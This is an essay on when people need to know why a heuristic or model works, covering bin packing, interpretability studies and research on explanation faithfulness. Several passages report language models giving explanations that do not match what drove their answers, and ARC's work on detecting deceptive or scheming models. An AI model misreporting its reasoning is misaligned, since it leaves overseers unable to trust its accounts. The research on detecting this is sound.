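Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that scientists can come to understand the world through a model whose workings they can't follow. In her view, the usual limit on their understanding is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, which she calls link uncertainty. Doctors have independent evidence that the look of a skin lesion is related to cancer, so a network that classifies photographs of lesions can add to their understanding even if it is opaque. Nobody has comparable evidence for a network that predicts people's sexual orientation from their faces, however accurate it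 is.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied that this is true only of a weak kind of understanding. They argue that explaining a phenomenon with a network requires knowing something about how the network works. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez points out that most classifiers pick up useful correlations and are not meant to uncover causes. Páez measures how well people understand a model by their ability to use it, manipulate it and make inferences about it. A person could do all of this with the husky classifier and still have to study the photographs to learn why relying on the background had worked.

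### Why the two-threshold rule saves bins

Herrmann and Pallez suggest that the rule's advantage depends on having few or no small items and many items still to come.

In the earlier example, BestFit puts an item of 60 into a bin with 75 units left, which leaves a gap of 15. No item is smaller than 20, so that tenth of the bin will stay empty. The two-threshold rule keeps the bin open for a later item that may fit more closely.

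Any item from 68 to 75 would fill the bin to within 7 units. These are 8 of the 81 equally likely sizes, so the chance that at least one such item arrives among the next *k* is

1 − (73/81)^*k*

The chance that at least one matching item arrives is 41% for the next five items and more than 99% for the next fifty. These figures are only a rough guide, because a matching item may go into another bin and a smaller item may go into this one first. But they show why it is better to wait when many items are still to come.

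Waiting wastes the free space in any bin that hasn't received its match when the items run out. With a short consignment, this can happen before the savings from waiting have built up. That would explain why the FunSearch program does worse than BestFit, on average, below about 90 items.

Herrmann and Pallez hypothesized both conditions and then tested them. The program's results improved relative to BestFit when they increased the number of items, as the explanation predicts. They also used the explanation to design rules for other mixes of items. For one mix with few small items and bins of capacity 100, they set the thresholds at 1 and 21 and used the emptiest suitable bin in the second step. The resulting rule beat BestFit by 3.4% on average. They tried only a limited range of mixes, so the explanation has good support but may not be complete.

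The same reasoning reveals how the rule can fail. Suppose every item has size 6, and the rule uses the thresholds that did best in their trials, 5 and 24. After 21 items, a bin holds 126 units and has 24 left. Another item would leave a gap of 18, which the rule rejects, so it opens a new bin. BestFit would keep going until the bin held 25 items. For 525 items, BestFit needs 21 bins and the two-threshold rule needs 25. This matches the worst case that Herrmann and Pallez give for rules of this kind:

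bins used ÷ fewest possible = *c* / (*c* − *b*)

where *c* is the capacity of a bin and *b* is the upper threshold. Here it is 150/126, or about 1.19.

A packer could apply the rule to all 525 items without making a mistake or noticing anything wrong. The packer could still carry out every step, and the card doesn't mention the size of the smallest item.

The colleague who heard that items would now start at size 5 instead of 20 is in a better position if he knows why the heuristic works. About one item in nine would now fit into a gap of 15, and only gaps below 5 are sure to stay empty. He therefore has grounds to suspect that his upper threshold is too high, though he would still need trials to find a better one. He might also think of switching to BestFit for the last few dozen items of a long consignment, when waiting for a match stops being worthwhile. Someone who knew only the three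 steps would have no reason to think of this switch, though it would also need testing.

### The case for requiring the reason

The argument that people need to know why a heuristic works can be set out in four premises:

1. The setting in which people use a heuristic can change.
2. After a change, the heuristic may fail even though every step still runs as before.
3. Only someone who knows why the heuristic worked can tell in advance which changes will make it fail.
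4. Using a heuristic safely means recognizing such a change before it does harm.

It follows that safe use requires knowing why the heuristic works.

*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* defends the third premise for human techniques. People who copy a technique without knowing why it works may keep succeeding as long as nothing changes. But if the original materials run out, or an old tool has to serve a new purpose, they will often need to know why the technique worked to adapt it. The article uses Plato's example of the road to Larissa to argue that a traveller is better off knowing why to take a road as well as which road to take. A traveller who knows the reason is that the road has the only bridge, for instance, will know not to set out after hearing that the bridge has collapsed.

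The third premise is too strong, because people can also find a heuristic's limits by testing it. Anyone who ran the FunSearch program and BestFit on consignments of different lengths would find that BestFit does better on short ones, even without knowing why.

A defender of the premise can reply that someone has to think of varying the length. A tester could also vary the order of the items, their average size, the capacity of the bins or the day of the week, and nobody can test every combination. A tester who knows why the heuristic works can narrow the search to the number of items and the supply of small ones. This reply is convincing, but it supports a weaker premise, that knowing why a heuristic works greatly reduces the testing needed to find its limits.

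A plausible explanation of why a heuristic works is also evidence that it does. A search that tries a million programs will find some that do well on the sample problems by luck. Fresh test problems will expose most of these, but only if they differ from the samples in the ways that will matter when the heuristic is used.

### Catching a ball without knowing how

One argument against requiring people to grasp why a heuristic works is that they often use heuristics successfully without knowing why they work. Gerd Gigerenzer's standard example is the gaze heuristic, which people use to catch a ball that is high in the air. They fix their eyes on the ball, start running, and adjust their speed so that the angle of their gaze stays constant.

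The reason it works is simple geometry. If the ball is at height *h* and at horizontal distance *d* from the catcher, the angle of gaze *θ* satisfies

tan *θ* = *h* / *d*

Keeping *θ* constant keeps the ratio of height to distance constant. If the ball is 20 metres up and 20 metres away, it must be 10 metres away when it has fallen to a height of 10 metres. As its height approaches zero, so does its distance, and the catcher and the ball arrive at the same place. While the ball is still rising, catchers need a variant in which the angle increases in a controlled way.

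Nick Reed, Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes found in 2010 that most people could not describe how their angle of gaze changes as they catch a ball. Some confidently chose descriptions that would have made them miss the ball if they had followed them.

A defender of the requirement can answer that catching a ball is an unusually forgiving case. Gravity doesn't change from one match to the next, a player sees at once whether a catch has succeeded, and a dropped ball rarely does much harm. The example shows that people don't always need to know why a heuristic works, but it is little evidence about heuristics whose setting changes or whose failures take months to appear.

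Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. They could rely on it because they had seen its effects in many patients. Knowing how it worked did not reveal all its dangers. In the early 1980s, researchers linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children, by comparing children with and without the illness.

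### Improving a wheel without understanding it

A stronger claim against the requirement is that people can improve a technique without understanding it. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this in Lille in 2019 with a wheel that had a movable weight on each of its four spokes. Students chose one of twelve positions for each weight, trying to make the wheel roll down a sloping one-metre track as quickly as possible.

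Two things determine the wheel's speed. The wheel is easier to spin when its weights are close to the axle, and it picks up speed faster at the start when they are placed unevenly so that its centre of mass begins high.

The students worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts, and everyone after the first saw the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. Their pay depended on their own results and those of the next person. Afterwards, they predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

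In the 14 chains that passed on only arrangements and speeds, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first person to 145.7 for the fifth. The wheel's time fell from about 29 seconds to about 25, and the fastest possible wheel would have taken about 23. The average score on the ten questions hardly changed, from 4.60 to 4.47.

In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a short written theory. Their wheels improved at a similar rate, and most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only 6 received one that covered both factors. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better than students who inherited none, but understood the other worse. They also tried a narrower range of wheels. A partial explanation can therefore do harm by discouraging people from looking at what it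 leaves out.

Other researchers have since disputed the finding about understanding. Osiurak and colleagues repeated the experiment in Lyon and described a possible flaw in the Lille questions in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. Students could answer "no difference", which was always wrong. Students who assumed that all three answers were equally common would have got about a third of the questions wrong for that reason alone. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran a further replication in Gothenburg, reported in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, and also scored the written theories.

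| Experiment | Measure of understanding | Change along the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Lille | Ten pairs of wheels, with "no difference" as an option | None |
| Lyon | Two tests of 24 questions, without "no difference" | Improved |
| Gothenburg | Ten pairs of wheels, without "no difference" | Slight improvement |
| Gothenburg | Written theories, scored from 0 to 4 | Improved up to the fourth person |

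Wheels got faster in all three cities. In Gothenburg, where 90 people took part, those with better theories tended to build faster wheels, but scores on the ten pairs of wheels were unrelated to speed. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the pairs were a poor test because they required people to compare wheels after practising only how to build them. They think the theories got worse at the fifth person because that person knew nobody would read theirs.

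Even the original result does not show that people need no understanding. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the anthropologist Olivier Morin pointed out that the students avoided arrangements of the weights that would have made the wheel worse in both respects. They therefore had some idea from the start of what mattered.

The experiments make it plausible that a technique can improve faster than people's understanding of it, because each person keeps what worked. FunSearch improves programs in much the same way. But everyone in a chain used the same wheel on the same track, so the results apply to improving a technique in a fixed setting. The argument that a person must understand why a heuristic works is about settings that change. To test it, researchers could lengthen the track after the fifth person and see whether people with better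 theories adapted faster.

### Thinking that one knows why

Requiring people to know why a heuristic works would achieve little if they could not tell whether they knew. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied this in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and locks. Participants then explained in writing, step by step, how some of them worked and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, often to their own surprise, and fell further when they had to answer a question that required real knowledge of the device, such as how to pick a lock.

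Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was far stronger for explanations than for facts, the plots of films or procedures such as baking biscuits. The contrast with procedures suggests that people judge more accurately whether they can carry out a rule than whether they can explain something. They may think they understand a device because they can see its parts and use it successfully. A packer who can recite the card and has used it for a year might likewise think they understand the two-threshold rule.

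This counts against any policy that relies on people's claims to know why a heuristic works, but it does not show that knowing why is useless. Rozenblit and Keil's method also suggests a remedy, which is to have people write out the explanation. A manager could ask the packer to name a change that would make the rule lose to BestFit, and then run both heuristics on such a consignment. A packer who answers "smaller items" or "shorter consignments" has passed the test, and reciting the card is no substitute for it.

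### A proof that a computer has checked

In many arguments about heuristics, nobody is sure the heuristic works, so it is hard to say what knowing why would add. A mathematical proof removes that doubt. A recent example concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of on/off switches obeys a list of rules, each mentioning at most three switches. An exact method for solving 3-SAT is a guaranteed algorithm, not a heuristic, but people can still know that it works without understanding why.

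Trying every setting of *n* switches takes 2^*n* steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every method needs at least 2^(*δn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *δ* greater than zero. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both companies' algorithms as

2^(*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*))

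Here *O* omits a constant factor. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, a Czech news report, OpenAI's proof also came in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The checked version has a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

Anyone who trusts Lean could therefore know that the hypothesis was false without reading the proof, but understanding why took more work. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days. Dias and Lima (2026) explained one of OpenAI's methods in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, using an example small enough to check by hand.

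The example has three switches and two rules: "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both rules. Counting them would be easier if the rules had no switch in common, because one could then count the settings for each rule separately and multiply. The method therefore introduces a dial, *T*, that gradually replaces switch 2 with switch 3 in the second rule:

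1. With the dial at 0, the rules are the original ones, and the count is the answer wanted.
2. With the dial at 1, the second rule mentions only switch 3. The first rule now allows three settings of switches 1 and 2, and the second allows one setting of switch 3, which gives 3 × 1 = 3.
3. Between these positions, a suitable formula for the count gives the straight line 5 − 2*T*. Its value at 1 is 3 and its slope is −2, so following the line back to 0 gives 5.

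In a large puzzle, the line becomes a curve. The method calculates the curve's value and slope at several dial positions where the puzzle nearly splits into small groups. From these, it reconstructs the curve and reads off the value at 0.

Knowing how the method works let Dias and Lima find some of its limits. To split a tangled puzzle, the dial has to cut many links between rules and switches, and it can cut each link at only a few positions. They used this to prove that one version of the method needs at least 2^(*c*√*n*) steps on typical random puzzles, where *c* is a positive constant. They also traced the constants in the proof of OpenAI's best bound and found that, for puzzles with a limited number of rules per switch, the proof guarantees an improvement over trying every setting only if the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits.

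*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) gives a reason for expecting such sizes. Each level of Anthropic's method squares the number of nodes in a network but reduces the exponent only by a constant factor, so three levels take a network from a thousand nodes to 10^24. A reader who knows this can see without further calculation that the method will be useful only for gigantic puzzles, which is the kind of insight de Regt has in mind.

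For other purposes, knowing that the method works was enough. Hundreds of papers had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Brunner and colleagues wanted to know which of their results would survive. They found that the new running time is compatible with a weaker hypothesis from 1990. If that hypothesis is true, many of the earlier results still hold in a slightly weaker form. This argument depends on how fast the algorithms are and doesn't require knowing why they are fast. Similarly, *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) applies a simplified statement of OpenAI's theorem to a wider class of problems without re-examining the proof.

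Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, told AFP that he would have preferred a human to disprove it and explain their thinking. In the interview, published in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), he added that the thought process behind a solution is often more valuable than the solution. A simpler proof explains why the method works but not how the AI came to think of it, which he might need to know to solve the next problem himself.

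### When the reason is worth having

The most defensible view lies between the two arguments. How much people need to know about why a heuristic works depends on how much harm a failure would do, how likely the setting is to change, and how hard it is to retest the heuristic.

A warehouse can use a learned packing heuristic without knowing why it works. It can record the size of every item and, each night, have a computer pack the same items with BestFit. If BestFit would have used fewer bins several days in a row, the warehouse switches to BestFit. This check catches a failure whatever its cause, even one nobody anticipated, and finding it late wastes only a few bins.

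A hospital that sorts heart-attack patients with the three-question tree can't treat the same patient again under a different rule, and it may take weeks to learn which patients the tree misjudged. If a new treatment works especially well for older patients, the age limit of 62.5 may no longer separate high risk from low. Doctors who know why age predicted risk can foresee this, but the hospital's records will show it only after the tree has misjudged some patients.

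Even when little is at stake, working out why a heuristic works can cost less than testing it. If the heuristic's setting changes every week, a warehouse might spend more on repeated trials than on finding the reason once. When the stakes are high, people may still have to rely on tests because nobody has found the reason yet. Doctors who prescribed aspirin before 1971 were in this position, and it would have been wrong to withhold the drug until someone could explain it.

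Often, someone other than the person using the rule needs to know why it works. Whoever writes the packer's card can say to use the steps only if no item is smaller than 20 and at least 90 items are coming. The packer can then recognize the two most important failures without knowing why they happen. But these conditions cover only the changes that the writer foresaw. If the warehouse buys larger bins or starts receiving items in order of size, someone who knows why the rule works has to decide whether it still applies, or the warehouse has to test it again.

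## Explaining a heuristic hidden in a model's weights

Someone writing the packer's card can check it against FunSearch's code. If a neural network had learned to pack the bins instead, the writer would have only the network's weights, and the card would be a hypothesis about them that could be wrong even if it were short and easy to learn.

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the system actually does. A clear explanation that predicts well can still be unfaithful. *Would this change your answer?* describes a case in which Qwen3-8B, a small language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its written reasoning gave the show's popularity as the reason. Anyone who believed this would have predicted the next pick correctly. But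 the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

Changing the order was enough to expose the false explanation, but someone had to suspect that the order mattered. Some false explanations are harder to catch because they predict every output correctly.

### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a small network that does addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. Hours on a clock face work the same way with 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. After training on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, the network answered nearly all the others correctly.

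Nanda and colleagues found that the network takes these steps:

1. Turn each of the two numbers, *a* and *b*, into an angle by multiplying it by *w*, and store the angle's sine and cosine. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the frequency *k* is a whole number.
2. Combine the stored values to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
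3. Give every possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer.
4. Do all this at five frequencies at once (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and add up the scores.

A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from the runner-up. For 50 + 80 modulo 113, the right answer is 17. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, while 17 scores 1. But 25 scores badly at two of the other frequencies, so if all five count equally, its total is 1.4, while the total for 17 is 5.

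Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. They replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons in one layer with values computed from simple formulas in sines and cosines, and accuracy did not change. When they removed everything except the five frequencies from the output scores, the network's error fell by 70%. Removing any one of the five made the error much larger. These tests are better evidence that the account is faithful to the network than correct predictions of its answers, because someone who thought the network added by carrying digits would predict the same sums.

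The explanation also helped Nanda and colleagues detect learning that was not visible in the network's outputs. Accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the training data and then rose sharply, a pattern known as grokking. By tracking the five frequencies, they found that the circular mechanism had been forming since about pass 1,400. Accuracy jumped later, as the network lost the answers it had memorized.

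Other networks learn the same task differently. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes two algorithms, Clock and Pizza, that Zhong and colleagues found and named in 2023. Clock is the algorithm described above. Pizza also places the numbers on a circle but uses the midpoint between them. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) adds that one network can run several such algorithms in parallel.

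Suppose someone explains a network that uses Pizza with the four steps of Clock. The explanation is clear and predicts all 12,769 answers, but it is wrong about the mechanism. Testing more sums can't expose the mistake, because those answers cover every possible sum. The mistake doesn't matter to someone who only wants sums, but an engineer who relies on the explanation to decide which parts to remove may break the network.

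### Arithmetic from many small rules

Language models learn arithmetic along with everything else in their training text, and the methods they learn can be much less tidy. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find which parts of a model matter, they replaced the activity of one part at a time with its activity on a different arithmetic problem and measured how much the answer shifted.

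Nikankin and colleagues most closely examined Llama3-8B, in which about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to carry out each of the four basic arithmetic operations. They matched 91% of these neurons to a simple pattern in the numbers. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to features such as whether the first number is even.

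Suppose four of these neurons are active for 226 − 68. One raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another those from 130 to 165, a third those that are even, and the fourth those that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Many numbers fit each rule, but only 158 fits all four, so it gets the highest total score, although no single neuron calculates the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a bag of heuristics.

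To check that the rules produce the model's answers, researchers disabled all the neurons that followed one kind of rule. Accuracy on sums that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, while accuracy on other sums fell less. The drop was partial because several other rules also support each answer.

Nikankin and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding that a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello relies on many separate heuristics. A move in Othello is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, so a local rule only has to cover one square and one direction. Nikankin and colleagues think such rules are enough to predict legal moves reliably, but that no heuristic is likely to work for every sum.

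### Is knowing every rule enough?

By Lipton's standard, the mechanism would be largely decomposable, since most of its parts have an intuitive meaning. A person who understands every rule in the bag, and knows that the model just adds up their effects, may seem to have nothing left to understand.

The model's mistakes are evidence against this view. Nikankin and colleagues found that the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than the problems it got right, so a shortage of matching rules doesn't explain the mistakes. The neurons' total push toward the right answer was slightly weaker on those it got wrong. Someone who knew every rule would therefore still have to add up the strengths of hundreds of neurons to know whether the model will get 226 − 68 right.

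In the modular-addition network, one pair of trigonometric identities explains why every sum comes out right. Someone who understands them can also predict that the network would be less accurate if it lost one of its five frequencies. A list of 3,200 neurons gives no comparable reason why their summed contributions should favour the right answer.

One could defend the list by arguing that a bag of heuristics has no deeper principle to grasp, and that someone who knows that overlapping rules of uneven strength produce the answers already knows the most important general fact about the mechanism. This is a good defense because that fact helps predict failures. It suggests that mistakes will be scattered among similar sums, whereas a person who carries digits carelessly makes mistakes mainly in sums that require carrying. But it doesn't identify which sums will fail, so it gives only a partial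 grasp of why the heuristic works.

The list is also only approximately faithful to the model. Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of rule by looking for patterns that people could recognize, and they counted a neuron as following a rule if its overlap with the expected prompts exceeded 60%. A neuron might therefore count as responding to even first numbers but not activate for 226 − 68. They acknowledge that researchers may impose human categories on a model that uses different ones.

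### Asking the model to explain itself

Reverse-engineering even the small adding network took a lot of manual work. Asking a language model why it gave an answer takes seconds, and the reply is in plain language. But the reply is another output of the model, and it may come from a different process than the answer did.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much such explanations help someone predict the model. They used counterfactual simulation, with other language models as predictors that answered first without the model's explanation and then with it. From the two accuracies, Mayne and colleagues calculated the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

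NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the largest improvement possible. If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations have removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the NSG is 30%. A negative NSG means the explanations made predictions worse.

Each question called for a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon resign, based on a short list of facts. The changed question described a real case that differed from the original in at most two of these facts. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, for an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%.

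Some explanations are much worse than the average suggests. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that, with equal numbers at risk, it was following the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading between 5% and 15% of the explanations. The explanations may not have caused all of these errors, because the predictors might have been wrong about some of the cases anyway.

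A control experiment by Mayne and colleagues suggests that most of the gain measured by NSG does not come from faithfulness, although they treat a high NSG as a sign of it. They replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations had an NSG of 30% to 36%, and the substitutes had an NSG of 28% to 33%, so explanations written without access to the original model provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Part of the benefit came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect the answer to change when it didn't. In cases where the answer stayed the same, they expected a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them.

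The remaining difference of 2 to 4 points may reflect some self-knowledge. *Would this change your answer?* tested for self-knowledge in another way and found none. It trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect one of them, and the model predicting itself did no better than the other.

### Why the studies disagree

Other studies have found anything from large benefits to none.

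| Study | What the model had to do | Who predicted it | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | Judge cases from a short list of facts | Five language models | +4 to +11 points |
| *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* | Answer yes-or-no general knowledge questions | A weaker language model | About +31 points |
| The same | The same | A stronger language model | About +15 points |
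| The same | The same | 28 people | +2 points |
| *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* | Answer questions about a passage | One language model | +3 to +4 points for explanations after the answer, +18 to +24 for step-by-step reasoning |
| *Would this change your answer?* | Respond to varied prompts, mostly from real users | Five language models | None, before training |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the kind of case tested. When a question consists of eight or nine facts, an explanation that names the two most important will often include the fact that is changed next. *Would this change your answer?* deliberately collected unexpected behaviour. In one case, a model explained a function that returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, and in 26 of 30 responses it gave the range as 2 to 9. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and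 "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 responses. A plausible account of the model's reasoning probably wouldn't mention the names.

Predictors also differ in how much room they have to improve. In both Mayne and colleagues' study and the one with 28 people, stronger language models predicted better without explanations and gained less from them. The weakness of the model being explained is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations from all six Qwen 3 models they tested helped, and one of the models whose explanations gave no benefit on unexpected behaviour belongs to the same family.

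*Would this change your answer?* trained models to explain their own behaviour, using explanations backed by experiments. Each explanation listed the changes to the prompt that had altered the behaviour. The trained models then wrote confident, specific explanations that were often wrong. These helped weak predictors, perhaps because they still contained some useful information. Strong predictors already did well from the conversation alone, and the explanations misled them.

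A direct test would use the same models and predictors on ordinary and unexpected decisions. If self-explanations helped only with the ordinary ones, they would be least useful where people most need them.

The form of the explanation also matters, but results differ on which form helps more. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, step-by-step reasoning helped to predict a model's answers far more than explanations written after the answer, but Mayne and colleagues found the reverse for the Qwen 3 models. Reasoning about a passage tends to repeat facts that help with the next question about it. Consistent with this, one model's reasoning also helped to predict other models' answers, with about three-quarters of the benefit it had for predicting its own.

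The result for people is discouraging. Reading explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but it raised their average confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. A persuasive detail led some people to switch from a right prediction to a wrong one. For example, one person read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would judge police work to be dangerous. A language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time on these yes-or-no questions, so studies that use language models as predictors provide little evidence about what people would learn.

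Reading the model's internal activity did not help predictors with unexpected behaviour either. *Would this change your answer?* tested three tools that translate this activity into concepts or plain language, and none improved predictions. The tools often picked up both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but one tool's output described the feature as causing the behaviour for only 0.6% of the changes that did alter the behaviour. Nanda and colleagues confirmed their explanation by altering the network. The experiment did not allow this because it would have come close to running the test itself.

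The models in Mayne and colleagues' study had no clear incentive to misreport their reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that it is an open question whether explanations would still help if a model tried to hide its reasons.

### Proofs that test an explanation

Faithfulness would be easier to judge if a false explanation gave itself away. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a way to arrange this by turning an explanation into a mathematical guarantee of the form

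average score of the model over all inputs ≥ *b*

The simplest proof is to run the model on every input, which requires no understanding of the model but soon becomes impossibly long. An explanation can shorten the proof by showing that the model must behave the same way on some inputs. The proof assumes the worst about anything the explanation doesn't cover. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general form, a program *V*(*θ*, *E*) that takes the weights *θ* and an explanation *E* and returns a guaranteed score, which is weak but still valid if *E* is false.

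Gross and colleagues tried to explain the heuristic learned by 151 small networks that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the number that receives the most. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4, so a 40 gets about 40 times as much attention as a 37.

| Proof | Calculations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
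|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million lists | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the network into three parts and check only lists with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof checks the network only on simpler lists. Each has the same largest and last numbers as an original list and takes its other entries from that list. If this type of network is right on all of these simpler lists, it must be right on the original. The shortest proof also relies on attention growing steadily with the size of the number. It does not analyze small irregularities in the weights, so it has to assume that they do as much damage as possible. For proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be stronger when the network fitted the explanation more closely, so its strength can serve as a rough measure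 of the explanation's faithfulness.

The main obstacle is that worst-case assumptions compound. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of several matrices separately, the errors were small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation for why such errors cancel out. The method also needs a precise description of the inputs and of what counts as a good output, which exists for lists of four numbers but not for the questions people ask a chatbot.

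Even a successful proof need not help a person understand the model. Gross and colleagues report that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights into the networks. Someone who trusts the 95.3% guarantee knows the network is right at least that often, but may not know which lists it gets wrong.

### Heuristic explanations and surprise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, wants to replace worst-case proofs with reasoned estimates. Its researchers presume that quantities are independent unless they have a reason to think otherwise. Suppose a calculation contains 100 small errors, each of them +1 or −1. In the worst case they add up to 100, but if they are independent, the total is typically about 10. Unlike a proof, such an estimate can be wrong, so ARC calls the arguments behind it heuristic explanations.

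To judge such an explanation, ARC proposed surprise accounting. An event with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of surprise, and a good explanation makes this sum small:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour, given the explanation

Suppose a network answers "yes" to 100 questions in a row. Someone who expected the answers to be random, like coin tosses, would have 100 bits of surprise to explain. Listing the answers doesn't help, because the list itself takes 100 bits. Then someone notices that the last neuron adds such a large constant to its input that it always produces "yes". If a random constant would be that large about once in a thousand times, this explanation takes about 10 bits instead of 100 and leaves nothing else to explain.

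ARC hopes to use explanations like this to estimate the chance of a disaster too rare to show up in tests. If a model does something catastrophic once in a billion inputs, a million trials will almost certainly miss it, but an explanation of how the model works might reveal that it is possible. ARC also hopes to use explanations to detect when a model produces a normal result for an abnormal reason. For example, a camera may show a diamond in a vault because the diamond is there, or because someone has put a photograph in front of the lens. If the usual explanation of the picture no longer applies, the system can raise an alarm even if nobody knows what has happened.

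One objection is that some behaviour has no explanation in the weights. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because that is what people write. If we let an explanation include this as a brute fact, we might also let it include "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to", and a deceptive model would then pass. ARC answers this by preferring the simplest facts about the data. The fact about Obama is simple, but a statement that this particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. This seems reasonable in principle, but in a real system the method would still have to separate facts about the world from facts about the model's workings.

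Critics have also doubted that anyone could decide which parts of a huge network deserve explaining. Until 2025, ARC expected to divide a limited effort among them according to importance, without knowing how to do so in a way that reliably caught scheming. In 2026 its researchers described a more ambitious plan, built on a family of estimates

*G*ₘ(*X* | *π*)

Here *X* is the quantity to estimate, *π* is the explanation and *m* is the amount of computation allowed. The plan is to learn a single *π* for the whole network during training, rather than a separate one for each behaviour. For a network with a trillion parameters, *π* would also have about a trillion. Researchers should then be able to estimate, for example, how much a chess network's chances fall when it loses its queen, more accurately than by playing out a set of games.

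ARC has not yet shown that this works for trained networks, even in purely computational settings where facts about the outside world don't matter. In practice, errors in the estimates could also be larger than a very small probability of disaster, or the alarms could go off too often to be useful.

If the plan succeeds, people will be able to get answers about a heuristic that none of them can read. An operator could ask how often a network will fail on a new kind of input and get a reliable number, so the network would be predictable in that sense. But an explanation with a trillion parameters is too long to fit on a card, and an operator who learns from it that the network will fail more often may still not know why.

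## Reading a heuristic that a model has written as code

When a model writes a heuristic as a program, people can read the rule directly instead of having to reconstruct it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote in *Nature* in December 2023 that FunSearch's programs "tend to be interpretable", but they were comparing them with lists of numbers, which is an easy standard to meet. A few lines of code generate one of the mathematical objects they found, a set of 237,984 vectors. Herrmann and Pallez applied their stricter standard to FunSearch's bin-packing programs in October 2025 and revised their study in June 2026.

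### How the search favours readable text

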